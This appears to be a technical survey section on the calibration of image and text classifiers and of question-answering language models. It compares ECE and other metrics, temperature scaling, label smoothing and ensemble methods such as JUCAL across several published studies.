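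The ranking of post-hoc methods also varies between studies. Temperature scaling did best on most of the 2017 image tasks, but isotonic regression and splines beat it on all six ImageNet models in 2025. The effect of temperature scaling also varies among underconfident models, as it raised PNASNet-5's ECE but cut ConvNeXt's to a sixth of its original value.

The effect of confidence offsets on the results carries over to new models. Anyone testing a new model can subtract its accuracy from its mean confidence, on familiar images and on each shifted dataset. This requires no bins and shows whether a falling ECE comes from confidence that follows accuracy or from two errors that cancel.

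## Do calibration rankings carry over between image datasets?

In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested 117,702 trained convolutional networks and found that a calibration ranking from one dataset was often a poor guide to the ranking on another. An engineer who picks the design with the lowest published ECE on CIFAR-10 may therefore not get the best-calibrated one for a new set of images.

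### 39,234 designs trained on three datasets

The networks come from NATS-Bench, a public collection for research on architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. All of them repeat a small block, the cell, within the same overall skeleton. A cell has six connections, and each carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, averaging over neighbouring pixels, passing the signal on unchanged, or passing nothing on. That allows $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, of which 6,466 are distinct. A second group keeps one good cell and varies the number of filters in five layers. Each layer has eight options, which gives $8^5 = 32{,}768$ designs.

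The two groups, called "topology" and "size" networks below, together contain 39,234 designs. The larger total counts each design three times because each was trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. ImageNet16-120 is a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes, 16-by-16-pixel pictures and 3,000 test images. On the CIFAR datasets, Tao and colleagues used 2,000 of the 10,000 test images to fit temperatures and the other 8,000 to measure calibration.

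The study computed 102 measurements. Ninety come from five binned metrics, each calculated with nine bin counts from 5 to 500, before and after temperature scaling. The other 12 include log loss, the Brier score and three calibration metrics that don't use bins.

### Kendall's rank correlation

To compare two rankings, the study uses Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Suppose models A, B, C and D have ECEs of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% on one dataset and 3%, 2%, 6% and 5% on another. Four models make six pairs. A and B swap places, and so do C and D, but the other four pairs keep their order:

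$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{4 - 2}{6} = 0.33$$

The coefficient is 1 if every pair keeps its order, −1 if every pair reverses, and 0 if half do. Without ties, a randomly chosen pair keeps its order with probability $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 67% here.

### How far one dataset predicts another

The table shows the coefficients for ECE.

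| Networks | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology, 1,000 most accurate | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.30 |
| Topology, all 6,466 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Size, 1,000 most accurate | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Size, all 32,768 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| 11 vision transformers | 0.53 | −0.38 | −0.27 |

Among all pairs of topology networks, the network with the lower ECE on CIFAR-10 also has the lower ECE on CIFAR-100 in 61% of cases, which is only a little better than guessing. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, only 39% of pairs keep their order between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120, which is worse than guessing and gives a rank correlation of −0.22. Noise in the ECE estimates can't explain why this correlation is negative, because independent noise on two test sets pulls a correlation towards zero. The true correlation may be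 even more negative.

Calibration rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 agree much better, but part of that agreement comes from very weak networks, some of which have hardly any convolutions in their cells. Restricting the comparison to the 1,000 most accurate topology networks cuts the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.30. The lower figure is more relevant for choosing a classifier, since nobody would consider the weak networks.

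CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different photographs, with different classes, from one larger collection. Tao and colleagues mistakenly describe the images as the same, and so find the weak relation between calibration results on the two datasets notable. The result is still useful because the images have the same size and source, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

A likely reason for the poor transfer is that the datasets differ in difficulty. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a network's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. On CIFAR-10, a search for the most accurate topology networks found designs with about 94% accuracy and an ECE of 4.25%, more than two thirds of the 6% limit on their overconfidence. This limit falls as accuracy rises, and among networks above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones did tend to have lower ECE.

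The networks that vary in layer width reach only about 45% accuracy on ImageNet16-120, which leaves far more room for calibration error. Widening every layer from 8 to 64 filters raised ECE from about 3% to 8% on this dataset but had a modest effect on CIFAR-10. A wide network can therefore rank well on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, but badly on ImageNet16-120.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned 11 transformers, pretrained on full-size ImageNet, on each dataset for 60 passes through the data and concluded that they behave like the convolutional networks. But unlike with the convolutional networks, the two CIFAR datasets agree fairly well, and CIFAR-100 does not agree with ImageNet16-120. For two unrelated orderings of 11 models, the coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so only the 0.53 clearly stands out from chance. The transformer results therefore support distrusting a ranking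 from ImageNet16-120, but not the claim that a CIFAR-10 ranking is a poor guide to CIFAR-100.

For six well-known convolutional designs, including ResNets and a DenseNet, the correlation in calibration between the CIFAR datasets was 0.60 with ordinary training and 0.33 with focal loss. Tao and colleagues call this minimal correlation. That description doesn't fit 0.60 well, but six models are too few to establish how strong the correlation is.

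### Rankings before and after temperature scaling

The networks' calibration ranking after temperature scaling had almost no relation to their ranking before it. With 15 bins, the correlation coefficient between ECE before and after scaling was 0.05 for the topology networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on CIFAR-100.

This makes sense given what raw ECE mostly measures. If a network is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the formula change nothing, and the sum collapses to

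$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy},$$

whatever the bins. One temperature can remove most of that average gap. The new ranking depends on whatever is left, such as overconfidence at one level and underconfidence at another, plus chance.

The number of bins matters much more after scaling for the same reason. The next table shows how well the ranking with 15 bins agrees with the rankings from finer bins.

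| Bins compared with 15 | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Even a small change has an effect after scaling. On CIFAR-100, going from 15 bins to 20 gives a coefficient of 0.78, so about one pair in nine changes order. Going from 5 bins to 500 gives 0.24, compared with 0.96 before scaling. (An appendix prints identical matrices for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120, evidently by mistake, so the CIFAR-10 figures here come from the main text.)

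Much of the reshuffling is probably noise. Tao and colleagues report that ECE after scaling doubles when the number of bins rises from 15 to 100 and grows fivefold when it rises to 500. Chance alone would produce similar growth. For a perfectly calibrated network, random gaps between confidence and accuracy grow with the square root of the number of bins, by a factor of 2.6 from 15 bins to 100 and 5.8 from 15 to 500. With 500 equal-mass bins, each would hold only 16 of the 8,000 CIFAR images.

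Noise may also explain some of the near-zero agreement between raw and scaled rankings, since a ranking that is mostly noise would correlate only weakly with any other. Ranking the scaled networks on two separate sets of test images would show how much of the order is real, but the study doesn't include that test. It recommends reporting results for several bin counts after post-hoc calibration, which is sensible but won't reveal noise that all the bin counts share.

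### Most metrics rank the networks alike

ECE does better in this study than its critics might expect. The table shows its rank correlation with six other metrics across all 6,466 topology networks, before temperature scaling.

| Metric compared with ECE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE with equal-mass bins | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov error | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
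| Kernel density error | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Maximum mean calibration error | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Classwise error, equal-width bins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Classwise error, equal-mass bins | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov error adds up the gaps between confidence and correctness in order of increasing confidence and takes the largest running total. The kernel density error replaces bins with smooth curves, and the maximum mean calibration error uses a kernel to compare predictions with similar confidence. All three avoid ECE's arbitrary bin edges, but they rank the networks in almost the same order.

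The metrics almost have to agree for networks that are overconfident throughout, because the running total then grows to the end, where it equals mean confidence minus accuracy, the same number as ECE. The agreement is good evidence that ECE can find the badly overconfident networks in a large and varied set, but weaker evidence that it measures the finer details of calibration correctly, since these metrics may all reflect the same large average gap.

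Classwise error with equal-mass bins is the exception, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it may be unreliable. They suspect the problem that Patel and colleagues reported, in which a single wide bin holds all the cases where the network is unsure. A classwise metric is supposed to detect errors that ECE misses, so disagreement with ECE would not by itself be a defect. But the equal-width classwise metric also detects such errors, and it still agrees with ECE at 0.81 or better.

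Sampling noise is another reason to distrust the equal-mass version. ImageNet16-120 has about 25 test images per class, and each of the 15 equal-mass bins holds 200 images. A very weak network that gave every class a probability of about 1/120 on every image would be almost perfectly calibrated. But chance gaps between its predicted probabilities and the observed class frequencies would still give it a classwise error of about 0.005, which is large when the average over 120 classes cannot exceed 0.017. A network that always gave the right class a probability near 1 would have almost no such gaps. Noise therefore raises the classwise error of weak networks, while ECE on this dataset tends to be higher for wide, more accurate ones.

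The data fit this explanation. The correlation between the two metrics is −0.41 across all size networks on ImageNet16-120, but 0.59 among the 1,000 most accurate topology networks, where strength varies less.

### Why the metrics disagreed in other studies

Nixon and colleagues ranked eight correction methods applied to one network and found that the choice among 32 metrics could put almost any of them first. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Tao and colleagues, who ranked thousands of uncorrected networks with ECEs on CIFAR-10 ranging from near zero to about 12%.

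If two metrics differ by up to half a percentage point on any given model, they will still rank networks with errors of 2%, 5% and 9% in the same order, but may disagree on the order of corrections that leave errors of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%. Different corrections also leave different kinds of error, as plain and per-class histogram binning did, so a pooled metric and a classwise one may rank them differently because they measure different errors. The NATS-Bench networks had similar training and differ mostly in how overconfident they are, which every reasonable metric detects.

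If this is right, the metrics should also rank networks differently after temperature scaling, and they do. Tao and colleagues tested seven models pretrained on a large collection of captioned images and fine-tuned on full-size ImageNet. ECE and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov error ranked them identically before scaling, but afterwards the rank correlation was 0.33. The correlation between ECE and equal-width classwise error fell from 0.52 to −0.05. For the 11 transformers on CIFAR-10, the correlation between ECE and the kernel density error fell less, from 0.89 to 0.45. Both sets of models are small, but the correlations fell in both.

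ECE is therefore safer for screening networks before post-hoc calibration than for choosing among them afterward, which is how papers on post-hoc calibration nearly always use it.

### Altered images and new training are different tests

Minderer and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. In their comparison of image model families, the models best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted versions of it. They inferred that designing models to perform well on familiar data probably helps on unfamiliar data too.

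Minderer and colleagues tested the same trained weights on blurred, redrawn or newly collected pictures of ImageNet's classes, while Tao and colleagues trained the same architecture again from scratch on other images with other labels. A trained network's tendency to be overconfident is stored in its weights, so it can persist when the pictures change, but a new training run on a dataset of different difficulty can produce a different tendency.

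The models in the earlier study also varied more, with families that differed in architecture, amount of pretraining data and training objective. Large differences between models are more likely to persist across datasets than small differences between networks that share an overall architecture and training procedure.

Seven versions of CLIP come close to a direct test, because CLIP can classify CIFAR images without any training on them. Using the same weights for both datasets, Tao and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.52 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, well above the 0.22 for the retrained topology networks. That fits the explanation, but with seven models a value this high could still be due to chance, and three of the seven were specialised for fashion or satellite pictures. After temperature scaling, the coefficient dropped to 0.05.

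Calibration rankings can also change when the models keep the same trained weights. In the satellite-image comparison by Lehmann and colleagues, adding simulated cloud almost completely changed the ranking of the classifiers. Minderer and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which compared calibration methods rather than architectures and found that improvements on familiar data did not always carry over to shifted data. The ImageNet result is best read as a finding about large differences between model families on variants of one dataset.

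### What the 117,702 networks leave out

There are very many networks, but their variety is limited. All the convolutional ones share a skeleton and a short list of operations, and every size network uses the same cell, chosen because it was the most accurate on CIFAR-100. The training recipe is fixed within each group, with 200 passes through the data for topology networks and 90 for size networks. The main comparison therefore doesn't measure the effect of label smoothing or large-scale pretraining, which can change calibration a great deal.

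The images are also only 16 by 16 pixels, so many ImageNet objects are barely recognisable. A network that is right less than half the time has far more room for overconfidence than a modern classifier on full-size pictures. The study tested only one post-hoc method, temperature scaling, so its transfer results concern rankings of networks and don't show whether a ranking of correction methods would carry over.

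The most important missing figure is how closely calibration rankings agree when the same designs are trained twice on the same dataset. If that agreement were only 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the coefficient of 0.22 with CIFAR-100 would be about half of what is achievable, but it would be only about a quarter if the agreement were 0.9. The coefficient of 0.64 between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 shows that training randomness doesn't hide all the differences between designs on those two datasets, but we have no such evidence for CIFAR-10.

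## Text and image classifiers tested under one protocol

The NATS-Bench comparison used only images, and the four text datasets of 2017 were paired with network designs not used for any image dataset. A fair comparison of text with images needs at least the same methods, metrics and fitting rules for both. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) attempted this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using seven methods and data from images, news articles and online advertisements.

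### The 2019 comparison of images, articles and advertisements

The first two methods were an uncorrected network and the same network with temperature scaling. The third was an ensemble, for which Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of the network from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. The fourth, dropout, switches off random units and averages the predictions from many passes. The fifth, stochastic variational inference, learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The last two restrict dropout or variational inference to the network's final layer.

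| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet | Rotated or displaced digits |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 | 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities |
| 20 Newsgroups articles, ten topics | LSTM, which reads a text word by word | Articles from the other ten topics |
| Criteo advertisements, clicked or not | Small fully connected network | Random values in place of some of the categories that describe an advertisement |

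On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all the methods had similarly low ECE when the distortion was slight. As it grew, ECE rose sharply for temperature scaling and rose least for ensembles. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

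Good results on familiar data often did not hold on shifted data. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. On the shifted advertising data, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles were best at most levels of shift in that data, but dropout did better once more than 60% of the category values were random.

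In the main image tests, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the network can be right and its confidence can be compared with its accuracy. The text network, however, was trained on only ten topics, and the shifted articles came from ten others. All its predictions on those articles were therefore wrong, and ECE would equal its mean confidence. So Ovadia and colleagues reported neither ECE nor the Brier score for shifted text. They instead measured how evenly the network spread its probabilities, and its accuracy above each confidence threshold on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar articles.

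Ensembles also did best on this test, but it measures whether a model is less confident when the topic is unfamiliar. In the closest image equivalent, networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling spread the probabilities more evenly than any other method there, but it made little difference on unfamiliar articles.

### BERT and RoBERTa on familiar and shifted text

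In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) used shifted texts whose correct answer is among the model's options. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers with 110 million parameters each, both pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text.

Each of the three tasks has a familiar and a shifted test set. In SNLI and the shifted set MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in the shifted set TwitterPPDB, it does this for tweets. In SWAG, it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, and the shifted set HellaSWAG is a version designed to be harder.

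The table shows ECE in percent, computed with ten bins and averaged over five training runs. Desai and Durrett fitted every temperature on in-domain data. The label-smoothed models were trained with a target of 0.9 for the correct class.

| Model and test set | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Smoothing and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.54 | **1.14** | 7.12 | 8.37 |
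| BERT, MNLI (shifted) | 7.03 | **3.61** | 3.74 | 4.05 |
| BERT, QQP | 2.71 | **0.97** | 6.33 | 8.16 |
| BERT, TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | **5.78** |
| BERT, SWAG | 2.49 | **0.85** | 10.01 | 10.89 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | **5.34** |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.93 | **0.84** | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI (shifted) | 3.62 | **1.46** | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2.33 | **0.88** | 6.11 | 8.69 |
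| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | **5.31** |
| RoBERTa, SWAG | 1.76 | **0.76** | 8.81 | 11.40 |
| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG (shifted) | 11.93 | 11.22 | **2.14** | 2.23 |

Ordinary training with temperature scaling has the lowest ECE on all the familiar test sets, but the smoothed models have lower ECE on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG. Smoothed RoBERTa even has a much lower ECE on HellaSWAG than on SWAG, although ordinarily trained RoBERTa's accuracy drops from 82% on SWAG to 42% on HellaSWAG. As with the underconfident image models, smoothing probably leaves confidence too low on familiar text, and this low confidence happens to match accuracy better once accuracy falls.

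MNLI is the exception because a temperature fitted to SNLI nearly suits it. Desai and Durrett also calculated the best temperature for each shifted test set. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI. The differences were much larger between QQP (1.39) and TwitterPPDB (2.79), and between SWAG (1.10) and HellaSWAG (2.77). The loss of accuracy would not have predicted these differences, since RoBERTa lost 12 percentage points between SNLI and MNLI but only 4 between QQP and TwitterPPDB.

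Temperature scaling made every smoothed model worse calibrated on familiar text, even though a temperature below 1 should raise confidence that is too low throughout. Either smoothing leaves errors that a single temperature can't correct, or the fitting went wrong. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) reports the same failure for the same two models. It also confirms that smoothing raises ECE on all three familiar test sets and lowers it on the shifted ones, except for RoBERTa on MNLI.

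### Newer text classifiers

Several papers from 2026 repeat parts of this design with newer models or other tasks. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) tested twelve fine-tuned BERT-type models on 22,380 texts. All were overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE of each to below 1.1%. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) tested versions of ModernBERT, a more recent model, on biomedical decisions. Temperature scaling left more error in these models, reducing their ECE from 8–9% to 4–5%.

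Temperature scaling also remains less effective under distribution shift. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), two classifiers with temperatures fitted on familiar texts had ECEs of 0.120 and 0.101 on texts from other sources. Average ECE was about 0.06 when the temperature was fitted on the new texts, but that requires labels for those texts.

Temperature scaling has the same weakness on images. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on clear satellite images and found that this barely changed ECE under simulated cloud, and made it worse from the fourth severity level up. Results for the Brier score were largely the same, but log loss was still lower with temperature scaling at the fifth level, so reporting only log loss would have hidden the fact that scaling had begun to worsen calibration.

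*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports better results for label smoothing, which lowered the ECE of larger language models on all three multiple-choice tests. The models had trained on general instructions, not on questions from those tests, so the setting is closer to Desai and Durrett's shifted test sets than to their familiar ones. Smoothing had also helped BERT and RoBERTa on one of the three tests, HellaSWAG.

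### Ensembles and the two constants of JUCAL

The 2019 comparison tested ensembles and temperature scaling only separately. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), researchers still judge other methods against ensembles, but the advantage of ensembles narrows once their individual members are calibrated. The two methods can be combined in either order. Pool-then-calibrate averages the members' probabilities and fits one temperature to the result, while calibrate-then-pool scales each member before averaging.

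Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, add a second constant because an ensemble can be uncertain for two reasons. Ten doctors may all say that influenza and pneumonia are equally likely, or five may be sure of influenza and five of pneumonia. The average is the same, but only in the second case do the doctors disagree. If $f_m$ is the vector of logits from member $m$ and $\bar f$ is the mean over all $M$ members, JUCAL replaces each $f_m$ with

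$$g_m = \frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}.$$

It then applies the softmax to each $g_m$ and averages the resulting probabilities. The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the disagreement around the mean. A grid search finds the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

Suppose the two members of a two-class ensemble both give one text a logit of 2, but give another text logits of 4 and 0. The average probabilities are 0.88 and 0.74. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the first average stays at 0.88 because the members agree, so $c_2$ has no disagreement to stretch. The second text's logits become 6 and −2, and its average falls to 0.56. A temperature fitted to the averages could lower the second only by lowering the first as well.

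The text experiments cover six tasks, each with models fine-tuned on the full training data or a tenth of it. The candidate models include versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 with 17 to 770 million parameters. A greedy search builds ensembles of 5 or 50 models by repeatedly adding the one that most reduces log loss on held-out data. The table gives log loss with full training data.

| Task | Classes | Test texts | 50 models, uncalibrated | 50 models, pool-then-calibrate | 50 models, JUCAL | 5 models, JUCAL |
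|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 14 | 70,000 | 0.0349 | 0.0331 | **0.0288** | 0.0290 |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 7,600 | 0.1541 | 0.1510 | **0.1423** | 0.1479 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 10,776 | 0.1137 | 0.1130 | **0.1090** | 0.1143 |
| SetFit | 3 | 62,833 | 0.5310 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 | **0.4965** |
| Tweet sentiment | 3 | 3,534 | 0.4763 | 0.4758 | **0.4680** | 0.4772 |
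| IMDB, film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 0.1050 | 0.1042 | **0.0983** | 0.1005 |

Pool-then-calibrate hardly changes the large ensembles, probably because the search has already chosen the models whose average has the lowest log loss. JUCAL lowers log loss by a further 2 to 13%. On four of the six tasks, five models with JUCAL beat fifty with pool-then-calibrate, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. The gains are smaller with a tenth of the training data, where the large JUCAL ensemble only ties with pool-then-calibrate on the tweets and is very slightly worse on IMDB (0.1257 against 0.1255).

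### Why calibrate-then-pool has a high ECE

Heiss and colleagues chart Brier scores and expected calibration error (ECE) for the text tasks and for convolutional networks on CIFAR and MNIST-style images. Overall, calibrate-then-pool is among the worst methods by ECE, although it comes second to JUCAL on every other metric, including log loss and the Brier score. They raise the usual objection to ECE, that an uninformative model can have a perfect score, but this doesn't explain why an informative method should have a bad one.

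The explanation lies in what averaging does to confidence. An ensemble's confidence is the largest of the averaged probabilities, and this can never exceed the average of the members' own confidences:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{mk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k p_{mk}$$

Here $p_{mk}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. If the members are calibrated, the right-hand side averages out to their mean accuracy. An ensemble is meant to be more accurate than its members, and when it is, its confidence is too low by at least the gain in accuracy. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that if the members and the ensemble all have top-label calibration, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member.

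Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect with ResNets on CIFAR-100.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 | 9.8% |
| Their average | 78.4% | 0.782 | 0.308 | 5.9% |
| Single networks, temperature scaled | 70.8% | 1.07 | 0.396 | **2.1%** |
| Calibrate-then-pool | 78.4% | 0.859 | 0.331 | 13.2% |
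| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | **0.770** | **0.303** | 3.4% |

Averaging the scaled networks raises ECE from 2.1% to 13.2% but improves log loss and the Brier score. Accuracy rises by 7.6 percentage points, which accounts for much of the new underconfidence, and disagreement between the networks lowers confidence further. Proper scores penalise this underconfidence only mildly. Confidence that is 0.13 too low adds about 0.017 to the squared error for the top class, whereas averaging lowers the Brier score by 0.065.

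This explanation assumes that each ensemble member has a temperature fitted to its own predictions. When Rahaman and Thiery instead fitted one shared temperature to the averaged prediction, the members were slightly overconfident and the ensemble was nearly calibrated.

On CIFAR-100, however, pool-then-calibrate also has better log loss and Brier scores, so the two methods rank differently than in the JUCAL experiments. This may be because the text models are more varied. Suppose one overconfident model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 and two others give it 0.30. The average is 0.53, and no temperature applied afterwards can move it below 0.5. If scaling each model first reduces 0.99 to 0.80 and leaves the others at 0.30, the average is 0.47 and the prediction changes. ResNets with the same design and training are likely to be overconfident by similar amounts, so scaling them separately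 gains little.

Averaging also explains part of the 2019 result, because it lowers confidence, which helps if the members are overconfident. But ensembles are not always better calibrated than single networks under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with Mixup, which tends to make them underconfident, and tested them on noisy images. A single network had an ECE of 6.6%, the plain ensemble 15.1% and pool-then-calibrate 1.7%.

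### Separating the kind of data from everything else

None of these studies isolates the effect of using text rather than images. Text tasks usually also have fewer classes, more disputed labels, smaller test sets and more heavily pretrained models, and each of these differences can affect the result.

The most direct evidence concerns disputed labels. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 for each pair of sentences. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full distribution of human labels, then compared their Brier scores against that distribution. The temperature fitted to single labels was worse on average by 0.003 for images and 0.079 for text.

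A distribution shift in the text data also contributed to that difference. ChaosNLI consists of especially ambiguous examples, while the ordinary temperature was fitted on normal ones. On the half of ChaosNLI drawn from MNLI, switching to the second temperature cut the ECE of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, from 0.241 to 0.041, even when measured against single majority labels. The ordinary temperature was therefore far off for reasons largely unrelated to how the study scored disagreement. The image models faced no such shift, because CIFAR-10H covers the normal test images.

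Pretraining improves calibration mainly under distribution shift, and not on every task. Desai and Durrett tested two older networks without pretrained transformers. On HellaSWAG, these networks had ECEs of 40.4% and 19.6%, compared with about 12% for BERT and RoBERTa. But on TwitterPPDB, the better of the two had a slightly lower ECE than either transformer, and on SNLI, where the test data resembled the training data, both older networks did. The older networks are also much smaller and have a different architecture, so the gap on HellaSWAG may not be due to pretraining alone.

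Training length affects calibration for both text and image models. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the calibration of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and the language model Llama3-8B on science questions. In all three, ECE was lowest early in training or fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. This fits the argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that language models are often better calibrated than image classifiers because language model developers stop training before log loss on unseen data starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point to improve accuracy.

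The effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate because changing the number usually changes the task's difficulty too. With the same ResNet-50 design, Xie and colleagues found that label smoothing raised ECE from 3.4% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 9.2% to 4.0% on CIFAR-100. So smoothing can worsen calibration on familiar images as well as familiar text. In both cases the models had little overconfidence to remove; BERT and RoBERTa had an ECE of 2 to 3% on familiar text before smoothing. The initial error seems to predict the effect of smoothing better than the kind of data does.

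On a small test set, chance differences in calibration error can look real. With 15 equal-mass bins and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model could have an expected ECE of up to 2.1 percentage points on the 3,534 tweets in the JUCAL experiments. On DBpedia's 70,000 texts, with 99% accuracy, the figure is 0.1. A one-point gap between two methods could therefore be chance on the tweets but a large difference on DBpedia. Bootstrap intervals don't solve this, because the bootstrap is biased upward when errors are small. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), which covers several text tasks, this bias left a few measured values below their own 95% intervals.

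## Language models that answer questions and state their confidence

The text classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of categories and give each one a probability. A language model asked to name the capital of Australia instead writes a reply, which might be "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a paragraph that ends with the name. The probability of any one wording can be far lower than the probability that the answer is right. Measuring calibration therefore requires a separate number for confidence, and someone has to grade each reply as correct or incorrect. The ECE formula then applies as before. Classwise and full calibration usually no longer apply, because there is no list of classes.

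### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, these probabilities can serve as confidence. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) let a model reason, append the words "So, the answer is" and compare the probabilities of the options. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which sum to 0.80, the confidence in A is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

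The simplest way to get a confidence score for a free-form answer is to ask the model for a percentage, which works even when its developer doesn't release token probabilities. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7, but this takes several times as much computation. A third method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. This requires access to those activations and a set of graded answers.

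For models that reason at length, it also matters when they state their confidence. Suppose a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts. Before an attempt, the best estimate of its chance of success is 0.625. After the attempt, the reasoning may show that the answer is almost certainly right or wrong. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train models to state their confidence at both points. They compare the first number with the success rate over all attempts and the second with the outcome of that attempt.

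### Grading and missing confidences

Benchmarks can grade multiple-choice answers just by comparing letters. For open answers, most use a second language model as the judge, which has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) requires proofs in theoretical computer science and counts a proof as correct if a verifier accepts it.

Grading errors can look like miscalibration. If a model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, but the grader rejects a tenth of its right answers, measured accuracy is 81% and ECE is 0.09. Errors in the answer key have the same effect.

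Benchmarks also need a rule for replies without a usable confidence, and their rules differ a lot:

| Benchmark | Treatment of a missing confidence |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Counts as 100% |
| ConfidenceBench | Counts as a random guess with 25% confidence |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Left out |

A wrong answer with no stated confidence adds the largest possible error on the first benchmark and no error on the third. The second is designed so that refusals are calibrated on average, so they add little to ECE. On that benchmark, GPT-5 Nano gave no usable reply 18.7% of the time, which probably makes its ECE misleadingly low.

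### The same confidence on different questions

Take a model that always states 90%. Its ECE depends entirely on how hard the questions are:

| Accuracy on the question set | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

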